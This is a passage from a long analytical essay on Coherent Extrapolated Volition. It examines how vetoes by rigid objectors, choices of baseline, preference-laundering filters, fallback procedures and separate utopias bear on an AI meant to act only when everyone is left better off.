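Another pair, Gregg and Jeff, could block every improvement in anyone's life. Both are determined to hurt heretics, and no bribe would change that. They belong to different religions, and every person is a heretic to at least one of them. If the AI gives anyone even a cake, Gregg or Jeff counts himself worse off.

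Economists can use the idea of a Pareto improvement without considering people who want others harmed. Cederborg imagines an economist, Erik, who calls his new policy a Pareto improvement. If someone pointed out that it would also benefit heretics, and that some people want heretics to burn, Erik would say that economic policy has no duty to satisfy those people. He can safely ignore them because they can't stop the policy. An AI that followed Dalrymple's restriction literally would give each of them a veto.

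### Looking for something Bob would accept

At first, the critic put the chance that objectors like Bob would leave no Pareto improvements at 20%. He thought this was enough to justify more research, but gave three reasons for not putting it higher:

- a 20% chance that beliefs like Bob's would not survive extrapolation;
- a 50% chance that some Pareto improvement would be compatible with those beliefs;
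- an 80% chance that the extrapolated parliament, with unlimited knowledge and time to reflect, would find some ingenious solution.

He warned that these figures were neither stable nor precise. If the three were independent, the chance that all failed would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. His overall figure of 20% fits better if they tend to fail together, as they would if Bob were very rigid.

The critic's 50% figure rested partly on the successor AI that cannot punish Dave, but Bob would blame the AI that created it. The critic also suggested creating many AIs of roughly human ability that would each improve the world without determining its fate. Cederborg replied that releasing them would itself determine the world's fate. This is plausible if a superintelligence releases them, since it could foresee much of what they would do and choose accordingly. Bob might not object if ordinary companies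 built the same AIs with no superintelligence involved, but that would no longer be CEV.

The critic had already considered an AI that makes twenty cakes and then dismantles itself, so that no unethical AI remains. He supposed this would not satisfy Bob either, because Bob judges the whole history of the world, not just how it ends.

Cederborg had two answers to the hope for an ingenious solution. First, he argued that intelligence helps when a Pareto improvement exists but is hard to find, whereas here none exists because one person demands what another refuses. Second, the restriction is part of the AI's goal. The AI works out which actions the restriction permits before the delegates start to negotiate, and at that stage nobody is trying to make sure that it permits any. If delegates could add actions by clever tricks, the fanatics' delegates could use the same tricks to bring back torture.

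If Cederborg is right, the critic's second and third reasons fail, and only extrapolation might still remove the block. By the critic's own figures, the chance that no Pareto improvement exists would then be 80%, four times his original estimate.

The critic later wrote that he had misunderstood the baseline. Once he saw that Dalrymple meant a world with no superintelligence at all, he called Bob's argument "100% correct". Bob thinks that switching on the AI is enough to put the future in the wrong hands, even if the AI then makes one cake or does nothing. The restriction would make the AI do nothing, but this would not satisfy Bob, because he wanted a world in which nobody had built it.

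### Changing the baseline

The critic therefore proposed a different baseline, in which the AI exists but does nothing. If creating it was a moral mistake, he argued, that mistake is in the past, and people should judge the AI's proposals by their effect on the future. Doing nothing would always be permissible, because it would leave no one worse off than the baseline. The AI could do more only if no one preferred it to stay idle.

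Bob no longer blocks everything. Suppose he values any AI that fails to punish Dave at −100, even an idle one, and values the benefits of a lenient AI at 10. The lenient AI is then worth −90 to him in total, which is worse than no AI (0) but better than the idle AI (−100).

Cederborg responded with the example of Bob2, who agrees with Bob about morality but does not consider something a person if it never acts. To Bob2, an idle AI is no more unethical than a rock, so a lenient AI makes things worse as soon as it acts.

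| | No AI | Idle AI | Lenient AI | Gain from the lenient AI over the idle one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0 | −100 | −90 | +10 |
| Bob2 | 0 | 0 | −90 | −90 |

The critic found Bob2's objections much less convincing than Bob's. He did not think the new baseline had solved the problem, but he no longer considered it the biggest one. Cederborg considered both views of an idle AI reasonable. He also thought that learning more facts would not lead the two men to agree, because each man's view is part of a core value.

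Bob2's position is weaker than the table suggests, because the world would not stay as it is if the AI did nothing. The critic pointed out that its makers or another group would probably try something else. Suppose there is a probability *q* that another AI then takes control, and that Bob2 considers it unethical and gets no benefits from it. The baseline is then worth −100*q* to him instead of 0, and he prefers the lenient AI if *q* is above 0.9. Someone who thought an unethical AI was almost inevitable might therefore accept one that brought him some benefits.

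Cederborg also considered a deliberately horrible baseline, in which the AI makes everyone feel that they are on fire for as long as it can. Almost any other future would be better for almost everyone, but Gregg and Jeff would still block every improvement. Cederborg used the example to show that even a very bad baseline does not guarantee that a Pareto improvement exists, and did not expect anyone to build such an AI.

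Lowering the baseline also weakens Dave's protection. If the baseline is burning all day, an AI that made him burn for half the day would count as making him better off. The idle-AI baseline has a milder version of this problem. If an idle AI would probably lead to someone else's AI killing everyone, Dave is protected only from treatment he considers worse than death.

Critics of economic efficiency likewise complain that there is no neutral baseline for judging it. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* replies that the most widely discussed forms of efficiency do not need a particular baseline, and that the others can still be useful approximations. The first reply does not help with Dalrymple's restriction, because Bob can be judged worse off only relative to some baseline. Accepting an approximation would allow the AI to leave a few people somewhat worse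 off, as might Dalrymple's original phrase "as close as possible". Cederborg expected such loosening to favour people like Bob, for the same reasons that the parliament favours fanatics.

### More options, and the temple stones

The critic next suggested that a superintelligence would have an enormous number of options. It might reach septillions of stars, and he expected this to allow many Pareto improvements unless people's demands were "pathological", like those of Gregg and Jeff. Cederborg answered that the number of options does not matter if one person insists on something and another rejects it.

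Both have a point, because whether any plan can satisfy everyone depends on what people object to. Suppose each of eight billion people independently has a 1% chance of rejecting any given plan. The chance that a plan satisfies everyone is then 0.99 to the power of eight billion, a decimal with about 35 million zeros before its first nonzero digit. If the AI can put each of a septillion stars to either of two uses, though, the number of possible plans has about 3 × 10²³ digits, so vast numbers of plans would still satisfy everyone. But if Bob rejects a feature that all the plans share, such as being run by an unethical AI, none of them will satisfy him.

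The critic thought the main difficulty was people who want others to be worse off. Cederborg answered with an example of two men who wish nobody any harm. Intef and Ahmose both believe that anyone with the power to restore ancient Egyptian temples must return them to their rightful state, but they disagree about when Egyptian religion was right. New Kingdom builders made a temple from the stones of an older, ruined one, and later the newer temple also fell into ruin. Intef wants to use the stones to rebuild the older temple, while Ahmose wants to rebuild the newer one.

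An AI could easily satisfy either man, and most people would be happy with either temple. But the same stones can't form both temples at once. If the AI rebuilds one, the other man considers it unethical, and if it rebuilds neither, both do. If both men, like Bob2, would rather have an idle AI than an active unethical one, the AI cannot act at all. Ignoring hostile preferences would not change this, because neither man has said anything about how the AI should treat other people.

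Ignoring the men's opinions about the AI itself might not remove the problem either. Cederborg supposes that if the AI stays idle, someone will eventually build a faulty AI that kills everyone and destroys the stones. Intef and Ahmose regard this as an accident, like an earthquake, and each would rather lose the stones by accident than see them deliberately kept from the right temple. A well-functioning AI could not arrange such an accident, because it would be destroying the stones on purpose.

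In real disputes, people might accept a compromise. The AI could rebuild one temple for a thousand years and then the other, or make a perfect copy of the stones. Intef and Ahmose can block everything without malice, but they must both reject all such offers and care more about the stones than about human survival. Cederborg accepted that very few people would let the world be destroyed over a temple.

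Without the restriction, neither man would have any special power in the parliament, because neither threatens anyone with something terrible. They are a problem because the restriction gives them a veto. Eight billion people can have about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ attitudes about how particular individuals should be treated, and more about things such as temples. Cederborg stressed that some objections would rest on ways of seeing the world that no designer had imagined. People arguing about taxes can ignore such attitudes and objections, but an AI that gives everyone a veto must take all of them into account.

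### Is one person in billions enough?

Cederborg repeatedly answered that objectors may be rare, but one among billions is enough. This is true of a strict veto if someone like Dave refuses what the objector demands, but it doesn't follow that such an objector must exist after extrapolation.

Cederborg's main argument that people like Bob exist is that each part of Bob's morality is common, but he did not estimate how many people hold all the parts. Suppose an objector must have five traits: he thinks heretics deserve punishment, believes a powerful being must punish them, would condemn that being for a single failure to do so, cares intrinsically who controls the future, and would give up every benefit to keep an unethical being out of power. The table assumes these traits are independent and equally common.

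| Share of people with each trait | Expected number with all five among 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 50 | about 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 |

Small changes in the first column therefore change the estimate from the population of a large town to possibly nobody. The traits are probably not independent. Someone who thinks rulers must punish heretics is more likely than most people to care deeply who rules, which would make the real numbers higher than these.

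Showing that most fanatics would soften is not enough. If 1,000 fanatics each independently have a 99% chance of softening, the chance that all of them soften is only about 0.00004, so at least one will almost certainly keep his objection. Even with 69 fanatics, the chance that at least one keeps his objection is slightly over 50%.

However, one discovery might change all their minds together. Let *c* be the chance that this happens, and suppose that otherwise each has a separate 1% chance of keeping his objection. The chance that nobody objects is then

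*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰.

If *c* is 0.2, this comes to about 0.20003. With a million objectors instead of 1,000, it would still be about 0.2. Once there are more than a few hundred objectors, their number hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on whether they share a belief that extrapolation would correct.

The people in Cederborg's examples do not all have the same reasons for what they want. Learning that no god exists might change someone who punishes heretics on God's behalf, but it might not change someone who punishes them for betraying their community. It also might not settle which temple Intef and Ahmose should have, if they value the temples for their own sake. Suppose there are five groups of objectors, each with an independent 50% chance that some discovery removes all its members' objections. If each group is large enough that someone in it would keep objecting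 without such a discovery, the chance that no objector remains is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

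## Excluding hostile preferences, and what to do if no agreement exists

If one objector like Bob keeps his objection through extrapolation, a strict veto leaves the AI with nothing it may do. Designers could avoid this by excluding certain preferences before combining the rest, or by deciding in advance what the AI should do when people don't agree. Utilitarians debated the first option long before CEV, because anyone who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible has to decide whether cruel ones count.

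### Leaving preferences out of the sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued that antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice should not count, even if they survive extrapolation. His *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977) defends a utilitarianism that, much like CEV, aims to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. A utilitarian cares about other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, he argued, and goodwill towards one person cannot require helping him to hurt another. Harsanyi excluded only the hostile part of the sadist's personality from the moral community, so the sadist's wishes for food and company still count as much as anyone's.

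This filter would catch a man who enjoys the thought of Dave's pain and would be sorry to learn that there were no heretics. It would probably miss Bob, because he would be relieved to learn this, feels no envy or spite towards Dave, and thinks of himself as upholding justice. Harsanyi's list could be extended to every wish for retribution, but it would then also cover a widow who wants her husband's murderer in prison.

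The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin excluded a different set of preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person gets for himself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He objected to counting external preferences because some people would then count for more than others. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from his admirers' preferences as well as his own. Similarly, people whom others despise would count for less.

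Dworkin's filter changes Bob's valuations much more. In the village of Bob, Dave and eighteen neighbours, Bob valued a lenient AI at −100 and a punishing one at +10. If his only personal stake is the cures and comforts that either AI would bring him, the filter makes both worth +10 to him. The lenient AI then leaves all twenty villagers better off than no AI would, so the veto no longer blocks it.

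But the filter removes kind preferences as well as cruel ones. The neighbours valued a punishing AI at 4 instead of 10 because they disliked seeing Dave suffer, and that dislike is also an external preference. Dave would still be protected without it, because his own −100 counts. Arbital argues against extrapolating animals' volitions, partly because the results might be very strange, and relies on extrapolated humans to care about animals. Those human preferences are all external, so Dworkin's filter would leave animals with no protection.

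Bob might also claim that his objection is personal, since he does not want to live under an unethical ruler. Dworkin considered cases like this, such as a white law student who wants white classmates for his own comfort. That preference looks personal, but the student would not have it without a view about how society should treat black people. Dworkin thought such preferences corrupt the count as much as openly external ones do. Bob's wish likewise rests on his view of how a ruler should treat Dave. But many respectable wishes also rest on views about how others should be treated, including the wish not to live under a government that tortures prisoners.

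Robert Goodin, a political theorist, named the practice in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguished filters on the inputs to a decision, which remove preferences before they are combined, from filters on the outputs, such as a bill of rights, which block certain results afterwards. He argued for filtering inputs on the grounds that if we respect people's preferences because we respect people, we have no reason to satisfy a preference that degrades someone. People also launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. For example, a councillor who wants a new road because it will ruin his rival's view will justify it publicly by its effect on traffic.

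A rule that the AI may never torture anyone filters outputs. It protects Dave completely, but Bob keeps his veto because he can still object to every AI that obeys the rule. Self-censorship would not remove the veto either, since Bob would happily state his reasons in public. Only a filter on inputs could remove it.

### The prude, the lewd man and the book

Filters on inputs have a drawback, which the economist Amartya Sen demonstrated in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example has a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. The prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to its influence. The lewd man thinks somebody should read it, and would most enjoy making the prude do so.

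| | The prude's ranking | The lewd man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Middle | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Worst | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man decides for himself whether he reads a book. If the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, the prude chooses that nobody reads it. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd man chooses to read it. These two decisions leave the lewd man with the book, but both men would prefer the prude to read it. A rule that also follows unanimous agreement must therefore reject this result too, which leaves no option it can accept.

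Sen proved that any rule will sometimes produce a cycle like this if it handles every possible set of preferences, always follows unanimous agreement, and gives at least two people control over at least one choice each.

The circle disappears if each man's ranking covers only his own reading. The prude then does not read the book, and the lewd man does. But both men would prefer another outcome, which the filter rules out. A designer who filters preferences this way must be prepared to overrule people even when they all agree, which is awkward for a proposal whose authority comes from agreement.

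In later work, Sen suggested that someone who respects other people's liberty may not want all of his own preferences to count. The prude could go on wishing that the lewd man would read something else, but ask society to disregard the wish. CEV already provides for this, because the AI checks whether a person wants a desire included in his volition. This check would exclude a reluctant meddler's desire but not Bob's, because Bob would ask for his to count.

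### Filters for an extrapolated humanity

The simplest filter a designer could add to CEV would delete every fundamental preference for other people to suffer. Fanatics who want to fill the universe with tortured heretics would lose that wish, and with it the threat that gives them so much power in the parliament of delegates.

Bob's objection to a lenient AI would not change, since Dave goes unpunished both under that AI and without any AI. The filter removes Bob's enthusiasm for a punishing AI but leaves the −100 he gives to a lenient one, so he would now object to both.

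In 2010, a LessWrong commenter proposed a test for a person, Bob, whose vengeful wishes survive many reasonable ways of extrapolating him. The test is whether Bob's volition would take account of the wishes of another person, Dave, who takes account of Bob's wishes whatever Bob does. Making Dave's consideration unconditional rules out bargaining, because Bob gains nothing by considering Dave's wishes in return and will do so only if he cares about them.

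The test applies to the different ways a person might turn out, so it need not exclude the whole person. Suppose extrapolation produces 100 versions of Bob, and 70 forgive Dave while 30 would ignore Dave even if he were unconditionally considerate. The test excludes those 30, and Bob no longer objects to a lenient AI. If all 100 would ignore Dave, Bob loses his say about everything, including matters unrelated to heretics. Harsanyi's filter would have kept Bob's other wishes.

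A third kind of Bob passes the test and still objects. He gives some weight to Dave's wish to avoid punishment and regrets the pain, but concludes that a powerful AI must punish Dave anyway, as a judge may pity the man he sends to prison. To exclude this Bob, a designer would have to specify how much weight is enough. The commenter conceded that the test was something of a hack, because people may often settle, after long reflection, on values that give no weight to what anyone else thinks.

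In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposed a filter that gives each person some control over which preferences about them the AI considers. The AI ignores a preference about a person, Steve, unless it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the AI taking it into account. The rule protects everyone whose volition the AI extrapolates. Fanatics could no longer threaten Steve with the worst punishment imaginable, so his delegate would have no reason to accept a lesser one.

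The rule's effect depends on what "about Steve" and "well-being" mean. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls is concerned for their well-being as he understands it. Extrapolation would correct him if he is wrong about souls, but it might not correct a man who thinks that a good life includes suffering what one deserves. Sen's prude could also claim to be concerned for another person's well-being, since he wants to protect the lewd man from a corrupting book. The rule is much safer if Steve's own extrapolated view determines what counts as his well-being.

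Bob's wish to have Dave punished is about Dave, so the rule removes it. His objection to an unethical AI seems to be about the AI. But a designer could read the rule more broadly, to cover any preference that changes when only Dave's treatment changes. The rule would then exclude Bob's objection too, because he would drop it if the AI punished Dave.

Even so, the designer has to decide what replaces the excluded preference. If Bob's ranking must ignore how the AI treats Dave, he must value the lenient AI and the punishing AI equally. Giving both +10 treats every AI as having done its duty, so Bob becomes a supporter, while giving both −100 treats every AI as having failed, so he objects to all of them. The rule doesn't determine which value is right, but if Bob has a veto, that choice determines whether the AI may act.

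The broad reading also does not affect Intef and Ahmose, because their quarrel over the temple stones is not about how the AI treats any person. Cederborg presented the rule as a way to remove one serious danger, and thought a design could satisfy it and still be bad.

### The fallback and the contributors' vote

Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard against the possibility that most people are, after extrapolation, "selfish bastards". In its example, 90% of humanity would cheerfully accept a world where they have rights but can own and hurt artificial people. The victims do not exist yet, so the extrapolation does not include their volitions. The AI's builders are in the horrified minority, and the majority want slaves so strongly that even a parliament of delegates would not stop them.

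The builders could respond by taking control of the future themselves, but CEV exists to avoid that. Arbital suggests a procedure that gives them less power:

1. The AI works out what everyone's coherent extrapolated volition would be.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets their combined volition approve or reject the result as a whole.
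3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out every part of a person's decision-making that would neither consult other people's volitions nor care about their welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' volition approves or rejects this fallback version.
5. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors cannot amend anything. Their votes can lead to only three endings, whereas a person who wrote the AI's values directly would choose among countless options. The AI also has to remove strategic thinking, so that extrapolated people don't adjust their wishes to get past the check and contributors don't reject a tolerable result in the hope of a better one. The contributors judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

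Arbital justifies the fallback as poetic justice. If someone complains that the AI has left out the part of him that would act without regard for others, the builders can ask why they should have regard for him, since by his own standard whoever has the power may use it.

This reply works well against a man who believes only in power, but Bob believes that power brings duties, so he can complain consistently. It is uncertain whether step 3 would exclude him. With unchecked power he would punish Dave, but he might look after the eighteen neighbours generously and listen carefully to what they want. A strict version would remove the part of him that disregards Dave's wishes. His objection to a lenient AI depends on the same conviction, so the fallback could also remove the objection, which a filter on malice could not do. A looser version would keep him because he does care about other people.

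The procedure may never reach step 3. Suppose designers combined it with a strict veto, and Bob's objection left the AI with no permitted actions. The contributors would then vote on an AI that does nothing. That may be disappointing, but it is hardly too horrible to allow, and the contributors must disregard whether the fallback would be better. They would therefore approve it, and Bob would have blocked the AI without triggering the fallback.

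Under the weighing Yudkowsky described in 2004, by contrast, Bob's neighbours outweigh him, so nobody needs to filter him out. The filters matter there only if hostile people are numerous, which is the concern raised on Arbital.

### Who chooses the filter

In his original essay, Yudkowsky considered and rejected a filter that would extrapolate people's compassion but leave out their hatred. Anyone who chose that filter would already have used a human mind to judge that compassion is good and hatred is bad. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate that judgment, as part of people's wish to be better, instead of relying on a programmer's list of good emotions.

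Yudkowsky did not assume that this would be enough. He called it a real possibility that 80% of people would turn out to be selfish after extrapolation, and would vote to let anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them. One questioner wanted certain rights to hold whatever the majority thought. Yudkowsky expected a successor to CEV to include a bill of rights, but he refused to write one because, he said, if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. If each right had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all ten right would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

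To explain his refusal, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda terrorists who were clever enough to build a superintelligence and honest enough to fear their own mistakes. He asked what advice he would give them, and resolved to follow it himself. He would not want them to exclude the volitions of people they thought wicked, so he should not exclude those of people he thinks wicked. If Bob were one of the programmers, he would see Dave's wish to protect heretics as antisocial, and his filter would remove it.

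Unlike a filter that explicitly excludes heretics, which protects one creed, the fallback tests only whether a person would consult others. Dave's friends and enemies could both agree to this test before they knew who would fail it. Still, somebody has to define "consult" and "care", and a programmer who knew Bob's case could choose definitions that excluded him.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, was less reluctant to exclude people. In *CEV: a utilitarian critique*, he wrote that he did not want the values of some people included, such as those who want to send members of other religions to eternal torture or to spread life through the universe however much that life suffers. He thought better information might remove some of these values, but that some conflicts between human intuitions cannot be reconciled. Including living humans but leaving out animals, the dead and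 people who might have been born is already a choice about values.

A commenter on the critique replied that excluding some people's values breaks the symmetry between humans and would be dangerous in practice. If whoever launches the first AI decides whose values count, every group has a reason to launch first, and careful work gives way to a race. The commenter thought the mistakes made in a race would matter more than almost any slight difference in values. This is a good reply to a contributor with ordinary disagreements, but it has less force for someone who expects to end up in another group's hell, since for him the difference is not slight. Tomasik later became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV, and wrote that cooperation means giving up part of what you want to avoid getting nothing.

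Another LessWrong commenter argued that you lose nothing by excluding people from the extrapolation. If almost any group would produce the same result, leaving people out doesn't change it. If the result depends on who is included, you gain by leaving out people whose values differ from yours. The argument is valid for someone who cares only about realizing his own extrapolated values, but anyone who also wants to treat others fairly, or who needs their cooperation, does lose something by excluding them.

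Whether a filtered result is still what humanity wants depends on who chooses the filter. If extrapolated people would choose the filter themselves, the result is theirs in the same sense as any other result of CEV. But they would have to choose it before it took effect, while Bob's preferences still counted. Under the 2004 rule the others could outweigh him, whereas under a strict veto he could block the filter just as he blocks the AI.

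If designers impose the filter, the result is what humanity wants within limits that the designers chose. Cederborg accepts this. He argues that an AI that simply does what a group wants cannot give Steve real influence over preferences about him, because billions of other people decide that question, as they decide all the others. On his view, an AI that is safe for individuals cannot simply carry out the group's will.

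### When volitions do not cohere

Yudkowsky did not want the AI to manufacture agreement. When readers asked how CEV would force people's volitions to cohere, he replied that it would not, and that "nothing" is one possible answer to the question of what humanity wants. An AI that finds its method inadequate should not produce a confident answer.

He did expect some agreement. He argued that the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up like the light waves in a laser, while the hatreds of rival groups cancel out, such as any between Israelis and Palestinians or between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast. If ten groups of equal size each want a different one of the others to suffer, a tenth of humanity favours harming any given group, and the group itself, another tenth, opposes it. The hatreds do not cancel if every group hates all the others, because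 nine tenths of humanity would then favour harming each one. They also do not cancel if each group has a veto, because each can block whatever benefits the others.

If people's wishes don't cohere on only some questions, such as pizza toppings, Arbital recommends that the AI leave those questions alone. Yudkowsky likewise wrote that if a person could develop in several directions, the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing for them.

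Non-intervention is harder to apply to Dave's punishment. If the AI doesn't intervene, Dave stays free, which is what he wants and what Bob calls a dereliction of duty. But if Bob's friends already hold Dave in a dungeon when someone switches on the AI, the same policy leaves him there. A LessWrong commenter pointed out in a similar discussion that an AI that does nothing favours people who are safe under existing arrangements over a persecuted minority.

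Arbital also considers how to help two people who want different drinks when you can bring only one. It suggests looking for a drink both would like or, if there is none, flipping a coin to decide who gets a drink he likes that the other doesn't mind. The coin flip is fair because the loser only gets a dull drink, whereas a coin flip between Bob and Dave would give Dave a 50% chance of being tortured.

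If people agreed on nothing, Yudkowsky would have allowed the designers to try another reasonable definition of what people "want". The search should cover few definitions, look only for coherence, and stop at the first acceptable answer. For example, the AI might extrapolate people further to see if their wishes cohered, try the steps in a different order if they didn't, and give up if that also failed.

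Three attempts at defining the extrapolation seemed reasonable to Yudkowsky. That would give the designers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits and would suggest that they were looking for an answer they liked. Arbital adds that after a dozen failures, the first version to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see. Limits on the number of attempts are meant to stop designers who find someone's objections inconvenient from redefining "want" until that person no longer objects, which they could otherwise easily do.

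### Is shutting down neutral?

The 2004 essay proposes that a young AI should shut down if it finds humanity's volition too chaotic to extrapolate. A working AI should also stop, or replace itself with something else, if it finds that people do not want their extrapolated volitions put into effect. So if most people agreed with Bob that no AI should decide the future, CEV would respect their view without a special clause.

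Yudkowsky also allowed the programmers to stop the project at any time before they irrevocably started the AI, but not to adjust its results. They could delegate the decision to a Last Judge, one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no.

The judge could easily make the wrong choice. Yudkowsky thought that any good future would contain something that would horrify people today, as films and interracial marriages would have horrified many Americans in 1800. A judge with Bob's values would reject every lenient outcome, and a very tolerant judge might approve an outcome that deserved rejection.

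According to the essay, anyone who says no before the final launch leaves humanity no worse off. That is true if the world otherwise stays as it is, but the essay also warns that careless researchers are likely to build an AI that destroys the world, at an unknown date. If the chance of this is 2% each year and the careful project spends twenty years rethinking its design, the chance of disaster in that time is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

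A rule of shutting down when in doubt therefore favours whoever prefers shutting down. Bob gets the outcome he ranked above a lenient AI, unless someone else builds one. Dave avoids punishment, but he and the neighbours lose the benefits they would have had, and he risks whatever another group might build.

Stopping can still be the best rule. If the designers cannot tell whether their AI would torture people, a 33% chance of disaster may be the smaller risk. The risk of stopping also depends on what was built beforehand. If the simpler AI that Arbital recommends building first had reduced the yearly risk from 2% to 0.01%, twenty years of rethinking would carry a risk of about 0.2%.

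### Separate futures

If people cannot agree on one future, each person might have their own. A 2024 LessWrong proposal, ELYSIUM (*Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind*), takes this approach. Years earlier, a commenter on Tomasik's critique had similarly suggested that simulated worlds could accommodate people's different values without CEV.

Letting groups live apart would settle many disputes. Villagers who want music all night and those who need sleep could live in different places. Fanatics who mainly want to live among believers could do so, and many people with hostile opinions might lose interest in heretics they never met.

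Bob would not accept a divided universe, even with a larger share for himself, because he objects to the division itself. Dave would be living happily in his own utopia, which Bob considers worse than Dave's present modest freedom because a powerful AI would have given it to him. Bob would also object that the AI dividing the universe and guarding the borders was deciding the fate of the world while leaving heretics unpunished. The AI could not satisfy him with a simulated Dave who appeared to suffer, because Bob wants the real Dave punished and would know, after extrapolation, that he was not.

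If each person controls everything inside his own world, some fanatics would accept one because they could create new heretics there and torture them. Keeping the worlds separate would protect the fanatics' neighbours but not these victims. To prevent the torture, the AI would have to enforce at least one law in every world, and the designers would again have to decide whose preferences that law may override.

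Yudkowsky considered giving everyone an individual volition instead of a collective one, and thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting point. For example, a six-month-old baby does not want to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's volition might turn it into a strange kind of super-infant, while its parents wept and had no say. He was not certain that this would be wrong, and imagined that people in the thirty-second century might approve. But programmers who began with separate volitions would have to get the rules between them right on the first attempt, because people would have no common procedure for changing those rules later. Starting with a collective procedure would still allow it to choose separate futures later.
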